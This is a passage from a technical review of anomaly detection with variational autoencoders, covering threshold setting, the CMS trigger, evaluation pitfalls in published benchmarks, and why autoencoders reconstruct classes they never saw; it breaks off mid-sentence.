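| Unseen classes | 80 | 20 | 100 |
| Known class | 495 | 9,405 | 9,900 |
| Total | 575 | 9,425 | 10,000 |

Only 80 of the 575 rejections are correct, or about 14 percent. The detector is not malfunctioning. There are 99 times as many known inputs as unseen ones, so a small share of the former outnumbers a large share of the latter. In general, if a fraction $\pi$ of inputs is unseen and the detector catches a fraction $d$ of them, the share of correct rejections is

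$$\frac{\pi d}{\pi d + (1-\pi)\alpha}.$$

If only one input in 1,000 were unseen, the share of rejections that are correct would fall to 1.6 percent. For half of the rejections to be correct in the original example, the false rejection rate would have to drop to about 0.8 percent while the model still caught as many unseen inputs. Changing the threshold to reject fewer known inputs normally means missing some unseen ones too.

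Whether 14 percent is acceptable depends on what happens to the rejected inputs. Someone reviewing them would find about one in seven from an unseen class, which may be a good use of time, but discarding them automatically would lose 495 good inputs to stop 80 unseen ones. Only 0.2 percent of the accepted inputs are from unseen classes, down from 1 percent before rejection.

By the same arithmetic, a score above the 95 percent quantile does not mean the input is 95 percent likely to be novel. Mittag, Dazeley and Vamplew (2026), in *OOD-RL-Bench*, also warn against treating reconstruction error as a calibrated probability of abnormality.

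### Maxima, percentiles and false-alarm rates

Some detectors use the highest known-class score as the threshold. *Latent Cluster Separation as a Regularizer for Lifelong Anomaly Detection* (Radhakrishnan and Japkowicz, 2026) studies a lifelong-learning detector that looks for intrusions in computer systems using a small VAE with a code of four numbers. The detector retrains as normal activity changes, and each time its threshold becomes the largest reconstruction error on the most recent training data. One of the detectors that Mittag and colleagues test predicts the next state of a simulated lunar lander and uses the maximum score on held-out data instead.

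If the threshold is the highest of $n$ held-out scores, the conformal argument shows that a new known-class input exceeds it with probability at most $1/(n+1)$, so 99 scores give a false rejection rate of about 1 percent and 999 give 0.1 percent. The rate therefore depends on the amount of data, although the engineer should choose it. Adding data can raise the threshold but never lower it, and a single mislabelled 9 with a large error can raise it enough that most other 9s are accepted. A training-set maximum has the same weaknesses and also loses the guarantee, because the model has already fitted those examples.

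The published results for the lifelong detector do not test its threshold rule, because they use the area under the precision-recall curve (PR-AUC), which summarises performance over all thresholds and equals 1 for a perfect detector. The basic version's PR-AUC was about 0.15 on sequences of Linux system calls, and 0.87 and 0.94 on two collections of network connections. Radhakrishnan and Japkowicz then added a training term that pulls each code towards one of eight learned centres. When they still used reconstruction error as the novelty score, PR-AUC rose to 0.19 on the system calls but fell slightly on the network collections. When they used distance to the nearest centre instead, it was 0.16, 0.78 and 0.95, in the same order as above.

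In the runs they inspected, at least 98 percent of the test codes in every task gathered around a single centre. They suggest that reconstruction error is less affected by this because it still compares the output with the actual input. That doesn't explain why distance did best on the third dataset.

A fixed percentile works differently when the engineer applies it to the incoming data, which may contain unseen classes, because it rejects the same share of every batch. A 5 percent cutoff rejects the highest-scoring 5 percent whether the batch contains only 4s or is half shoes.

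The rule makes sense when nobody treats a single rejection as a finding. Vami (2026), in *Model-independent searches and anomaly detection at the CMS experiment*, describes a search of this kind in data from the Large Hadron Collider, a particle accelerator at CERN. One of its five methods trains a VAE on jets, which are narrow sprays of particles, and scores them by reconstruction error. The search keeps the 1 percent most anomalous collisions and looks for a bump in their mass spectrum, because a new particle would produce an excess at one mass. This can work even if almost all of that 1 percent is ordinary background. The VAE's largest excess was 2.3 standard deviations, and none of the methods found one above 3.

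A single cut-off would have flagged collisions with very high mass as anomalous just because they are rare. The physicists therefore used quantile regression to let the threshold vary with mass. For a 99 percent quantile, this method fits a curve by penalising each unit of score above the curve 99 times as heavily as each unit below it. The best-fitting curve leaves about 1 percent of scores above it at every mass. *DECADE* (2025) applies the idea to real-time selection, where existing detectors favour high-momentum collisions. For handwritten digits, an engineer could let the threshold depend on the amount of ink, so that bold 4s are not falsely rejected more often than thin ones.

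Radar engineers set the threshold from a prescribed false-alarm probability. Rouzoumka and colleagues chose 1 percent, so their threshold is the 99 percent quantile of the target-free scores. They cite a general inequality that bounds the error in the resulting false-alarm rate, and the bound shrinks in proportion to the inverse square root of the number of samples. With 1,000 independent samples, it guarantees at 95 percent confidence only that the rate is within 4.3 percentage points of the target, which is little help when that target is 1 percent. The Beta distribution gives a much tighter estimate, with a standard deviation of 0.3 points. However, neighbouring radar echoes are correlated, so 1,000 of them provide less information than 1,000 independent samples.

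Quantiles also allowed the team to combine the VAE with a classical detector whose scores are on a different scale. They converted each score into a p-value, the share of target-free scores that are at least as high, and computed

$$S = -\big(w \log p_{\text{classical}} + (1-w)\log p_{\text{VAE}}\big),$$

where $w$ is a weight between 0 and 1. Both detectors examine the same echoes, so their p-values are not independent and textbook formulas for combining them would give the wrong false-alarm rate. The team instead computed $S$ on target-free data and took a new 99 percent quantile for each of 16 velocity bins. (Their formula gives a p-value of zero to any score above all the target-free ones, which makes $S$ infinite. Adding 1 to both the count of higher scores and the sample size, as conformal methods do, avoids this.)

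At this fixed false-alarm rate of 1 percent, the VAE did poorly on real sea recordings mostly when targets had almost no velocity towards or away from the radar, where echoes from the waves are strongest. In most other velocity bins, it detected weaker targets than the classical detectors could. The rate is still high for practical use, because with 96 distances and 16 velocity bins it would produce about 15 false alarms each time the radar scanned the whole area.

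### A rate budget at CERN

CMS, a large experiment at the LHC, runs a VAE that may select only a limited number of events. Protons collide there 40 million times a second, and the experiment can store only about 1,000 of these events in full. A system called the trigger selects them in two stages. Gandrakota (2024), in *Real-time Anomaly Detection at the L1 Trigger of CMS Experiment*, explains that the first stage has 4 microseconds to cut the flow to about 100,000 events a second. Most of its rules select events with signatures that physicists expect. The VAE, named AXOL1TL, instead selects events that are unlike an ordinary collision. Any event that no rule selects is permanently lost.

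The VAE's inputs are the momenta and directions of up to 10 jets, 4 electrons or photons and 4 muons, plus the missing energy. Zipper (2023), in *Testing a Neural Network for Anomaly Detection in the CMS Global Trigger*, reports that 10.5 million "zero bias" events, which CMS records without regard to content, were used, half to train the model and half to set the thresholds.

The version that ran in 2024 does not compute a reconstruction error. CMS removed the decoder to save time and hardware, and the score is the sum of the squares of the eight latent means:

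$$S(x) = \sum_{i=1}^{8} \mu_i^2$$

This is the part of the KL term that depends on the means, without the factor of one half. Zipper reports that dropping the rest did not affect performance. The calculation takes 50 nanoseconds.

CMS chooses the threshold from the desired trigger rate, according to slides by Quinnan (2024). Selecting 1,000 events a second out of 40 million means keeping one in 40,000, so the threshold sits at the 99.9975 percent quantile. Only about 130 of the 5.25 million events used to set the threshold would lie above it, which gives the resulting rate a statistical uncertainty of about 9 percent. In simulations of a Higgs boson decaying into four bottom quarks through two lighter particles, Zipper found that adding the VAE to the existing trigger raised the share of these events caught by 46 percent at 1,000 events a second, 100 percent at 5,000 and 133 percent at 10,000.

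In practice, CMS runs five thresholds at once and treats the selected events differently. Gandrakota reports that those above the middle threshold go into storage with minimal information, while those above the strictest one receive full reconstruction. A plot by the CMS Collaboration marks rates of about 450 events a second for the strictest threshold, 1,500 for the middle one and 3,800 for the loosest. The CMS Collaboration's *Unsupervised anomaly detection for real-time data acquisition in the CMS experiment* (2026) gives the yield for 2024, including how many events no other first-stage rule selected:

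| Threshold | Events recorded | Selected by no other rule | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medium | 4.22 billion | 738 million | 17.5% |
| Tight | 2.62 billion | 318 million | 12.2% |
| Very tight | 0.95 billion | 48 million | 5.0% |

According to Vami, the extra events take up less than 1 percent of the first stage's total rate. But the share of events that only the VAE selects falls as the threshold rises, so a stricter threshold mostly picks out events that CMS would have kept anyway. The VAE gives its highest scores to busy, energetic collisions, which the conventional rules are already designed to select. The events that only the VAE selected have not yet produced a discovery, and the Collaboration says that physicists still need to analyse them.

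CMS has since changed the score to the squared reconstruction error in version 5, introduced in 2025 (Giacalone, 2026, *Machine learning for trigger, reconstruction and generation*). At the same total rate, version 5 catches a larger share of most simulated signals than version 4. It also added a new network to extract features, so the improvement may not come from the score.

The anomaly trigger at ATLAS, another LHC experiment, has started with a much lower rate limit. Giacalone gives its first-stage rate as one event per second, against a target of 500. The trigger also uses only an encoder.

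Before CMS let the VAE select any data, it ran the model on a duplicate of the trigger hardware that received live inputs but had no control over what the experiment saved. This test showed the actual rates in advance and exposed a small mismatch between hardware and software. At one threshold, the hardware selected 742 events and a software copy selected 741, but their decisions differed on 19 events. These events clustered near the thresholds, and Zipper attributes the differences to rounding. Some mismatches like these are likely when an engineer sets a threshold with one implementation and deploys another.

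### Drift and retraining

Every guarantee in this section depends on new known-class inputs resembling the held-out ones. If the post office replaces its scanner and all digits become slightly greyer, the 4s may get higher scores, which would raise the false rejection rate.

When known-class scores shift upward, the false rejection rate grows by a larger factor if the threshold was set for a lower rate. If the scores are Gaussian and their mean rises by half a standard deviation, a false rejection rate of 5 percent becomes 12.6 percent, about 2.5 times as high, while a rate of one in 40,000 becomes about 7.5 times as high.

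The CMS Collaboration reports that its trigger is limited by scores that shift with the detector's condition and with pileup, the number of proton collisions that overlap in one recording. The system therefore needs continuous monitoring and periodic retraining. Thresholds tied to a controlled rate made it workable in the meantime.

A program could adjust the threshold automatically. *RL Driven Anomaly Detection for Adaptive Trigger Menus at the LHC* presents a proof of concept in which a learning algorithm moves the threshold after each batch of events to hold the background rate at 5 percent as pileup changes. Outside a simulation, this is harder because the overall rejection rate also rises when more unseen inputs arrive. If a sorting office suddenly received thousands of 9s, a program that held total rejections at 5 percent would raise the threshold until it accepted most of them.

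To tell the two cases apart, the engineer needs fresh inputs that are known to be normal and whose selection did not depend on the score. At CMS, the zero-bias recordings serve this purpose because new physics is too rare to affect them much. For digits, a person could label a random sample of all incoming images and recompute the quantile from the 4s.

The threshold falls each time it is reset using inputs that the detector has accepted instead of labelled 4s. The accepted inputs exclude every 4 that scored above the old threshold, so the 95 percent quantile of the accepted 4s is only the 90.25 percent quantile of all 4s, and the new threshold rejects 9.75 percent of all 4s. After five such resets, the detector rejects 26.5 percent of 4s, even if the 4s have not changed.

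When the known class has changed a great deal, a new threshold may not be enough, and the model may need retraining. Retraining changes all the scores, so the engineer also needs held-out data from the new period to set a new threshold. If the recent inputs used for retraining include unseen classes, the model may learn to reconstruct those too.

The lifelong detector automates the decision to retrain. It measures the Wasserstein distance between older and newer data, which is roughly how far the values in one set would have to move to match the other. It retrains when this distance is large or after a fixed number of steps, mixing stored examples from earlier periods into the new training data to keep the VAE from forgetting them. This seems to work reasonably well, since after the basic version had learned all its tasks, its average PR-AUC on the earlier ones had changed by no more than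 0.005 on any of the three datasets.

The change detector also has a threshold, which proved hard to set. At the default value, the system treated each dataset as a single unchanging concept. Radhakrishnan and Japkowicz halved the value after tuning it on the system calls, where the detector then found three concepts. With the same setting, it found two concepts in one collection of network connections and still only one in the other.

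## Measuring how well unseen classes are rejected

An engineer can set the threshold using held-out 4s, but needs labelled test images from other classes to estimate how many 9s or shoes the detector accepts. Researchers usually either treat the remaining classes of the same dataset as unseen or use a second dataset.

### The one-versus-rest test

A one-versus-rest test turns an ordinary labelled dataset into a series of one-class problems. On MNIST it works like this:

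1. Choose one digit, such as 4, as the known class. Train only on the 4s in the training portion, and hold some of them back to decide when to stop.
2. Score all 10,000 images in the test portion. There are 982 4s and 9,018 other digits.
3. Compute the AUROC from the two groups of scores.
4. Repeat the first three steps with different random starting weights, and average the results.
5. Do the same with each of the other nine digits as the known class, then average over the ten digits.

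The number of runs per class varies between papers. Perera and Patel (2021), in *A Joint Representation Learning and Feature Modeling Approach for One-class Recognition*, trained ten models per class, or 100 for a ten-class dataset. Liznerski, Ruff and colleagues (2020), in *Explainable Deep One-Class Classification*, used five runs per class.

Another version of the test ignores the dataset's own training and test split. It trains on 80 percent of the known class and tests on the other 20 percent plus an equal number of random images from unseen classes. *OCGAN* (Perera, Nallapati and Xiang, 2019) reports that its autoencoder-based detector had an average AUROC on MNIST of 0.975 with the standard split and 0.977 with the balanced one. The results are close, as expected, because AUROC does not depend on the proportion of known to unseen images. Other measures, such as PR-AUC, do depend on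 it. If unseen images count as the positive class, random scores give a PR-AUC of about 0.9 in the standard test and 0.5 in the balanced one.

The strength of the one-versus-rest test is that all the images come from the same source. Every MNIST digit has the same size, background and preparation, so a detector of 4s cannot succeed by using differences in camera or file format. But a good result shows only that the detector can reject the other nine digits.

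Also, a high AUROC with 1 as the known class means only that a model of 1s rejects other digits, not that models of other digits reject 1s. An and Cho's VAE, trained on the other nine digits, usually scored unseen 1s as more normal than digits from those nine classes. Tonnaer ran the same kind of test with 2- and 32-dimensional latent codes and found an AUROC close to 0 in one case where 1 was the unseen digit.

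### Testing on a second dataset

The other common design trains on one dataset and takes the unseen images from another. CIFAR-10 is often used for training. It has 60,000 colour photographs of 32 by 32 pixels in ten classes, four of vehicles and six of animals. The unseen images might be house numbers from the SVHN dataset or photographs of other objects from CIFAR-100, which shares no classes with CIFAR-10.

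A detector's measured performance depends heavily on the choice of second dataset. Xiao, Yan and Amit (2021), in *Do We Really Need to Learn Representations from In-domain Data for Outlier Detection?*, collected results for detectors trained on CIFAR-10. One detector, which combines a VAE with a second generative model, had an AUROC of 0.83 against house numbers but only 0.62 against CIFAR-100. Testing it on house numbers alone would greatly overstate its ability to reject unfamiliar objects.

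A foreign dataset can sometimes be the harder test. Glow, a generative model that computes exact likelihoods, had an AUROC of 0.083 against house numbers and 0.582 against CIFAR-100. The VAEs in *Likelihood Regret*, trained on clothing and tested on digits, also tended to score the unseen images as more normal than the familiar ones. Testing on a second dataset can therefore expose failures that a one-versus-rest test would miss.

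Datasets can also differ in ways unrelated to their subject. A faulty resizing step added artificial noise to early versions of two popular test sets, which were made by shrinking larger photographs. Xiao and colleagues list three detectors tested on both the faulty and corrected versions of one set, LSUN. The detectors' AUROCs fell from 0.892, 0.893 and 0.975 on the faulty images to 0.816, 0.788 and 0.903 on the corrected ones, so part of the original performance came from detecting the noise.

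An engineer whose detector of 4s will meet both 9s and stray photographs needs both kinds of test, and should report them separately.

### Results by class

A plain VAE does well in the one-versus-rest test on MNIST digits. Perera and colleagues report an average AUROC of 0.970 for it in the OCGAN paper. The AUROC is 0.999 when the known class is 1, 0.997 when it is 0, and 0.973 when it is 4. The lowest values are 0.936 for 2 and 0.923 for 8.

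Fashion-MNIST, a set of clothing pictures in the MNIST format, is harder. Liznerski and colleagues report an average of 0.82 for an autoencoder on this dataset, and only 0.56 on 30 classes of ImageNet photographs.

On CIFAR-10, the VAE in the OCGAN paper averages only 0.583. The table below compares its results with those for a VAE in *Latent Space Autoregression for Novelty Detection* (Abati, Porrello and colleagues, 2018) and with Perera and Patel's results for a convolutional autoencoder, which include the standard deviation over repeated runs.

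| Known class | VAE, Perera and colleagues | VAE, Abati and colleagues | Autoencoder, Perera and Patel |
|---|---|---|---|
| Airplane | 0.700 | 0.688 | 0.591 ± 0.051 |
| Automobile | 0.386 | 0.403 | 0.574 ± 0.029 |
| Bird | 0.679 | 0.679 | 0.489 ± 0.024 |
| Cat | 0.535 | 0.528 | 0.584 ± 0.012 |
| Deer | 0.748 | 0.748 | 0.540 ± 0.013 |
| Dog | 0.523 | 0.519 | 0.622 ± 0.018 |
| Frog | 0.687 | 0.695 | 0.512 ± 0.052 |
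| Horse | 0.493 | 0.500 | 0.586 ± 0.029 |
| Ship | 0.696 | 0.700 | 0.768 ± 0.014 |
| Truck | 0.386 | 0.398 | 0.673 ± 0.030 |
| Average | 0.583 | 0.586 | 0.594 |

With deer as the known class, the first VAE puts about three quarters of the pairs in the right order. With automobiles or trucks, it gets 61 percent of them wrong, which is worse than chance. Reversing the score would help for these two classes, but an engineer with only truck photographs can't know that.

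An average of 0.583 also means that training achieved very little, since a randomly initialised network averages 0.575 in the CIFAR-10 results that Xiao and colleagues list.

The autoencoder has nearly the same average as the VAEs, but its results on individual classes are quite different. It does better than guessing on trucks and automobiles and much worse than the VAEs on deer. Trucks are therefore not a hard class for reconstruction methods in general. The result depends on the network and the image preparation as well as the class.

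Two tests of nominally the same method can disagree just as much. Chalapathy, Menon and Chawla (2019), in *Anomaly Detection using One-Class Neural Networks*, also tested a convolutional autoencoder on CIFAR-10. Their average AUROC was 0.67, and with birds as the known class they got 0.715, compared with 0.489 in the other test. The higher score is odd because they had added unseen-class images to the training data, equal to 10 percent of the number of known-class images, and such contamination normally makes detection worse.

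### Where the VAE figures come from

Perera and colleagues cite Kingma and Welling for the VAE row of their OCGAN table, but Kingma and Welling introduced the model without running this test. The figures almost certainly come from Abati and colleagues, whose table matches the OCGAN table to three decimals for four other methods on every class of MNIST and CIFAR-10. The two tables differ slightly for the VAE and for the detector that Abati and colleagues propose, which averages 0.641 on CIFAR-10 in their table and 0.617 in the OCGAN table. Perera and colleagues probably copied the numbers from an earlier version of Abati and colleagues' paper.

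Abati and colleagues gave the VAE the same encoder and decoder as their own detector and held back 10 percent of the training images for validation. They scored the test images by the ELBO, so the familiar 58.3 percent does not measure reconstruction error alone. The closest result is in their supplement, *Latent Space Autoregression* (2019), which reports the two parts of their own detector's score separately. Reconstruction error alone reached 0.949 on MNIST and 0.603 on CIFAR-10, but they trained that detector's autoencoder together with a second network that estimates how probable each code is.

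Later papers reprint the VAE figures. *Discriminative Multi-level Reconstruction under Compact Latent Space for One-Class Novelty Detection* (2020) lists 0.9696 for MNIST. Yamaç, Mustu and colleagues (2026), in *When Does Unsupervised Learning Succeed or Fail?*, still use 58.3 percent as the VAE baseline on CIFAR-10. That figure comes from one architecture from about 2018, so it does not measure how well VAEs perform in 2026.

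Copying figures from other papers also spreads mistakes. In Xiao and colleagues' CIFAR-10 table, the row for PixelCNN, a model that predicts images pixel by pixel, contains its MNIST results, so the AUROC for automobiles is listed as 99.5 percent. The OCGAN paper reports 42.8 percent. Xiao and colleagues took their comparison figures from another paper, so the error may have started there.

### Averages that hide failures

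The CIFAR-10 average combines classes on which the VAE works moderately well with classes on which its ranking is reversed. The AUROC for a single known class is itself an average over all the unseen classes. Suppose a detector of 4s separates them perfectly from eight of the other digits but has an AUROC of only 0.60 against 9s. If every digit is equally common, its overall AUROC is

$$\frac{8 \times 1.00 + 0.60}{9} \approx 0.956.$$

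The detector looks excellent and is nearly useless against the digit most easily mistaken for a 4.

Much stronger detectors can also have a high average AUROC while rejecting one unseen class poorly. Xiao and colleagues tested a detector built on a network pretrained on a large collection of photographs. With cats as the known class, its average AUROC was 0.874, but its AUROC against dogs alone was 0.584. A table with one row per known class and one column per unseen class makes such pairs easy to find.

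Averaging AUROC over different kinds of image damage can also mislead. Yamaç and colleagues trained a VAE on sharp, clean photographs and tested whether it could detect degraded ones. The AUROC was 0.998 for added noise and 0.133 for blur, because the VAE reconstructs smooth images more accurately than detailed ones. The average over all 16 tests, which also covered rain and underwater pictures, was 0.452. This is close to the 0.5 expected from random guessing, and it hides the detector's strong but opposite responses to noise and blur.

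### Choosing a model with help from unseen classes

A one-class detector should be trained and selected without data from unseen classes, but some test protocols break this rule. Yamaç and colleagues train only on the known class but choose which version of the network to keep using a validation set that includes unseen classes, following the protocol of a 2025 paper by Ghafourian and colleagues.

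Choosing a model by its AUROC on unseen classes can raise results considerably. Suppose a team trains 20 models on trucks, and their true AUROCs vary around 0.58 with a standard deviation of 0.03. If the team has only trucks, it must choose without knowing these values and will get 0.58 on average. Measuring AUROC on a validation set of unseen classes would let it pick the best model, which will score about 0.64. The improvement is real for those unseen classes, but a factory with no recordings of broken motors could not have made that choice.

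A comparison between two methods remains fair if both benefit from the same selection. Yamaç and colleagues compare their own autoencoders this way, with the same network design and selection rule for each. But their CIFAR-10 table also compares their best result, 71.7 percent, with an older result of 58.3 percent for the VAE. The two results came from different networks and selection rules, so the 13-point gap does not measure the benefit of the new training method.

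This kind of help can be less obvious. Chalapathy and colleagues tuned a rival method on 10 percent of the test samples, which gave it an advantage. They also set one parameter of their own detector to the actual share of anomalies in the data, which an engineer would rarely know.

### Too few runs

Training the same network twice gives different results because the starting weights and image order are random. In Perera and Patel's table, the autoencoder's AUROC for frogs is 0.512 with a standard deviation of 0.052. A single run could easily give 0.46, which might be taken to mean that the ranking is reversed for frogs, or 0.56, which might be taken to mean that the method works.

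Averaging over ten classes reduces this noise. If the runs are independent, the spreads in the table imply that an average based on one run per class has a standard deviation of about 0.010. The difference between two such averages then has one of about 0.014, so a lead of one percentage point means little. (Perera and Patel print 2.7 points beside the autoencoder's average, but that is the mean of the ten class spreads and not the spread of the average.)

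They also point out that the published results for OCGAN and for the detector of Abati and colleagues each come from a single trial. On MNIST, OCGAN scores 0.975 and the VAE scores 0.970, but without repeated runs it is impossible to tell whether that difference would hold with another random seed.

### Misses at the working threshold

AUROC summarises every possible threshold, but a detector in use has only one. For a simple illustration, suppose that known and unseen scores both follow Gaussian distributions with the same spread, and that the unseen ones have a higher mean. If $d$ is the distance between the means in standard deviations and $\Phi$ is the cumulative distribution function of a standard Gaussian, then

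$$\text{AUROC} = \Phi\!\left(\frac{d}{\sqrt{2}}\right), \qquad \text{miss rate} = \Phi(t - d),$$

where $t$ is the threshold, measured from the known-class mean. It is 1.645 for a false rejection rate of 5 percent and 2.326 for 1 percent.

| AUROC | Missed at 5% false rejections | Missed at 1% false rejections |
|---|---|---|
| 0.75 | 76% | 92% |
| 0.90 | 43% | 70% |
| 0.97 | 16% | 37% |
| 0.99 | 5% | 17% |

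A detector with an AUROC of 0.75, about what the VAE achieves for deer, misses three quarters of the unseen images even when the engineer accepts 5 percent false rejections. With an AUROC of 0.97, the VAE's average on MNIST, it still misses more than a third at the stricter threshold. Real scores are rarely Gaussian, so two detectors with the same AUROC can have quite different miss rates, which can only be determined by measuring them.

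Yamaç and colleagues reproduced an earlier autoencoder trained on the digits 4, 5 and 7 together. It ranked images reasonably well, with an AUROC of 0.866, but its decisions at the chosen threshold were poor, with an F1 score of 0.693. If the test set contains all ten digits in equal numbers and unseen digits count as positive, rejecting every image would give an F1 score of 0.82.

### A checklist for published results

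- Look for a result for every known class, and check whether any is below 0.5.
- Find the unseen class that the detector confuses most often with the known one. It matters more than the average if that class will turn up in use.
- Check that the unseen images resemble what the detector will meet, and that they went through the same resizing and file format as the known ones.
- Ask whether anyone used unseen classes to choose the network, the stopping point, the score or the threshold.
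- Compare the claimed improvement with the spread over repeated runs. If there was only one run per class, ignore small differences.
- Look for the miss rate at a threshold set on known-class data, at a false rejection rate that the application can tolerate.
- Find out who measured the baselines, when, and with which score and image preparation.

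## Why a VAE can reconstruct classes it never saw

Training does not constrain reconstruction error outside the known class, so the inputs that a VAE reconstructs well can extend far beyond the 4s. *Wasserstein normalized autoencoder for anomaly detection* (2025) calls this problem "outlier reconstruction". It is easiest to understand in a linear network, where a short proof shows that it always happens.

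### The linear case

A linear autoencoder computes its code and its output by matrix multiplication alone. At the best solution it does the same thing as PCA. It finds the $k$ directions in which the training data vary most and projects every input onto the flat subspace that those directions span. Let the columns of a matrix $V$ be these directions, at right angles to each other and of length 1, and subtract the training mean from all data first. The reconstruction is then

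$$\hat{x} = V V^\top x, \qquad V^\top V = I.$$

Now take any point in the subspace. It has the form $a = Vc$ for some list of $k$ numbers $c$, and its reconstruction is

$$\hat{a} = V V^\top V c = V c = a.$$

The error is exactly zero for every choice of $c$. The point can also be as far from the data as we like. For any training example $x$, the step from $x$ to its projection is at right angles to the subspace, so Pythagoras' theorem gives

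$$\lVert x - a \rVert^2 = \lVert x - VV^\top x \rVert^2 + \lVert VV^\top x - a \rVert^2.$$

As $a$ moves outward from the outermost projected example, the last term grows without limit for every $x$, while the reconstruction error of $a$ stays at zero.

Suppose the known class lies along the diagonal of the plane, at points such as (1, 1) and (2, 2), and the code is a single number. The network replaces both coordinates of an input with their average. It maps (100, 100) to itself, for a score of 0. It maps (1, 1.4), a slightly noisy valid example, to (1.2, 1.2), for a score of 0.04 + 0.04 = 0.08. Any threshold that rejects (100, 100) also rejects the valid example.

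Pixel values have limits, so no image of a digit can be as extreme as (100, 100). But the subspace also contains images within those limits that are not 4s. For example, it contains the average of any two reconstructed 4s. If one is upright and the other strongly slanted, the average looks like a double exposure, and the network reconstructs it perfectly.

### Extrapolation in nonlinear networks

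Bouman and Heskes (2025), in *Autoencoders for Anomaly Detection Are Unreliable*, extended this old result to nonlinear networks. Most modern networks use rectified linear units (ReLUs), which output their input if it is positive and 0 otherwise. For points on the diagonal between (0, 0) and (3, 3), a single ReLU is enough:

$$h = \max\!\left(0,\ \tfrac{x_1 + x_2}{2} + 1\right), \qquad \hat{x} = (h - 1,\ h - 1).$$

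The unit is active for all the training data, so the network behaves as if it were linear and again reconstructs (100, 100) with an error of 0. The ReLU raises the error only in the opposite direction, where the unit switches off. The input (−100, −100) gives $h = 0$ and the output (−1, −1), so its squared error is 19,602.

Larger networks can behave the same way near the edge of the data. Far enough out in one direction, no more units switch on or off, and the network reduces to a fixed linear map plus a constant. Bouman and Heskes tested this on two-dimensional datasets of 100 or 200 points. One autoencoder, trained on a single Gaussian cluster, reconstructed an area well outside the data almost perfectly, with lower errors there than in much of the cluster. The encoder and decoder usually don't match perfectly in the linear region, so the error may rise again further out.

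Networks built from sigmoid units did not extrapolate like this, probably because a sigmoid's output levels off for large positive or negative inputs. Bouman and Heskes relate the difference to smoothness, since a ReLU has a kink and a sigmoid does not, but a smoothed ReLU also becomes linear for large inputs. Engineers rarely use sigmoids throughout a deep network because they make it hard to train.

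### Interpolation, and the experiments on digits

Sigmoid networks had a different fault. When trained on data that formed two clusters, they had low reconstruction error in a strip between the clusters, where the units responsible for each cluster overlapped. A ReLU network trained on two clusters also reconstructed an area between them well.

Bouman and Heskes then trained a convolutional autoencoder on MNIST with a code of two numbers, which let them map the whole code space. They decoded each point on a grid of codes into an image, passed that image back through the autoencoder, and measured its reconstruction error.

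With the digits 4, 5 and 7 as training data, they found an area of low error beyond the training codes. An image generated from that area shares some features with the three digits but is not recognisable as any of them. Its error was 0.014, while the lowest error on any training image was 8.47. A network trained on 0s and 1s had a small low-error area where the codes of the two digits meet. The image from there, a mixture of a 0 and a 1, had an error of 0.022 against a training minimum of 1.61. (Their formula averages over pixels, but an average squared error cannot exceed 1 when pixel values run from 0 to 1, so these figures are probably sums.)

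The gap between 0.014 and 8.47 arises partly because the decoder generated the test image, which therefore contains only what the decoder can draw. A real 4 also contains small irregularities that a two-number code cannot represent, and these raise its error. A generated picture of a good 4 could therefore also have a much lower error than any real 4. The result is still worrying because the image was not a digit, yet any reconstruction-error threshold that accepted even one training image would also accept it.

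A low-error area outside the training codes can be harmless. The network trained on 0s and 1s also had one at the edge of the 1s, and the images from it were 1s drawn at an unusual angle, which a useful detector should accept.

Whether Bouman and Heskes could easily find these faults depended on the digits and the random seed. In some runs, a low-error area vanished after one epoch (a full pass through the training data) and reappeared after the next. Two detectors with the same design could therefore have different blind spots even if their errors on held-out 4s were nearly the same.

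Real images from unseen classes can also fall into the blind spots that generated images reveal. In *Improving Reconstruction Autoencoder Out-of-distribution Detection with Mahalanobis Distance*, Denouden, Salay and colleagues (2018) trained an autoencoder with a 16-number code on 0s alone and found other digits that it reconstructed better than at least 48 percent of the test 0s. A threshold low enough to reject those digits would also have rejected about half of the genuine 0s. They attribute this to such digits lying close to the surface of images that the decoder can produce, but in a part of it where the training data have no codes.

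### What changes in a VAE

Bouman and Heskes, and Denouden and colleagues, used plain autoencoders in all their experiments. Unlike these, a VAE adds noise to the code during training and uses the KL term to pull codes towards the prior.

The effect of the prior can be worked out exactly for a linear VAE with one code entry, whose best solution is a probabilistic form of PCA. Suppose the data are centred on (0, 0), with variance $\lambda = 1$ along the diagonal and $\sigma^2 = 0.02$ across it. The VAE still projects each input onto the diagonal, but it then shrinks the result towards the centre by a factor of

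$$1 - \frac{\sigma^2}{\lambda} = 0.98.$$

The VAE reconstructs (100, 100) as (98, 98), for a squared error of 8, so the most extreme point can now be detected from its error. But it reconstructs (5, 5), seven standard deviations from the centre, as (4.9, 4.9), for a squared error of only 0.02. The table compares this point with the valid point (1, 1.4), leaving out constants that all inputs share.

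| Input | Squared error | KL term | Negative ELBO |
|---|---|---|---|
| (5, 5) | 0.02 | 26.0 | 26.5 |
| (1, 1.4) | 0.08 | 2.9 | 4.9 |

Squared error alone still ranks the distant point as more normal. The negative ELBO ranks the points correctly because it also includes the KL term, which grows with the square of the code's distance from the centre.

The KL term does not help detect inputs that the VAE reconstructs by interpolation. If open 4s have codes near −2 and closed 4s have codes near 2, a nonsensical mixture with a code of 0 lies where the prior is highest, so it gets a lower KL term than either kind of 4. The noise may make this worse because the decoder receives a slightly different code for the same image each time. It therefore has to produce sensible outputs for a neighbourhood of codes, which tends to fill the gaps between training examples.

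Experiments suggest that VAEs share the problem. Xiao and colleagues found that a VAE trained only on images of clothing reconstructed handwritten digits surprisingly well, and that one trained on CIFAR-10 photographs did the same for house numbers. *Rethinking Autoencoders for Medical Anomaly Detection from A Theoretical Perspective* (Cai, Chen and Cheng, 2024) compared plain autoencoders and VAEs, both with 16-number codes, on two sets of chest X-rays and two of brain scans. Their AUROCs for detecting abnormal images differed little: 0.675, 0.564, 0.859 and 0.826 for the plain autoencoder, and 0.679, 0.564, 0.853 and 0.806 for the VAE. The VAE was better at marking which pixels belonged to a tumour.

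### The identity shortcut and its rebuttal

Several researchers blame unwanted reconstruction on an "identity shortcut", the indiscriminate copying that a bottleneck is meant to prevent. *BoRAD* (2026) still gives this explanation and attributes the shortcut to excess capacity.

Some networks do learn to copy their input. Hanaoka, Nakao and colleagues (2026), in *Quasi-Binarized Autoencoders*, built a large autoencoder for medical images with skip connections, which carry detailed features from the encoder to the decoder, bypassing the narrowest layer. When nothing limited the information on these paths, the average AUROC over seven datasets was 0.590, and on two of them it was below 0.5. With noise added to every path, at the level that worked best on the test data, the average rose to 0.805. The architecture was otherwise unchanged, which is good evidence that copying caused the poor result.

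Cai and colleagues argue that the shortcut cannot explain failures in ordinary autoencoders with short codes. They consider the linear layers on either side of the code, which reduce $D$ features to $d$ numbers and expand them again. To copy every input, the two weight matrices would have to satisfy

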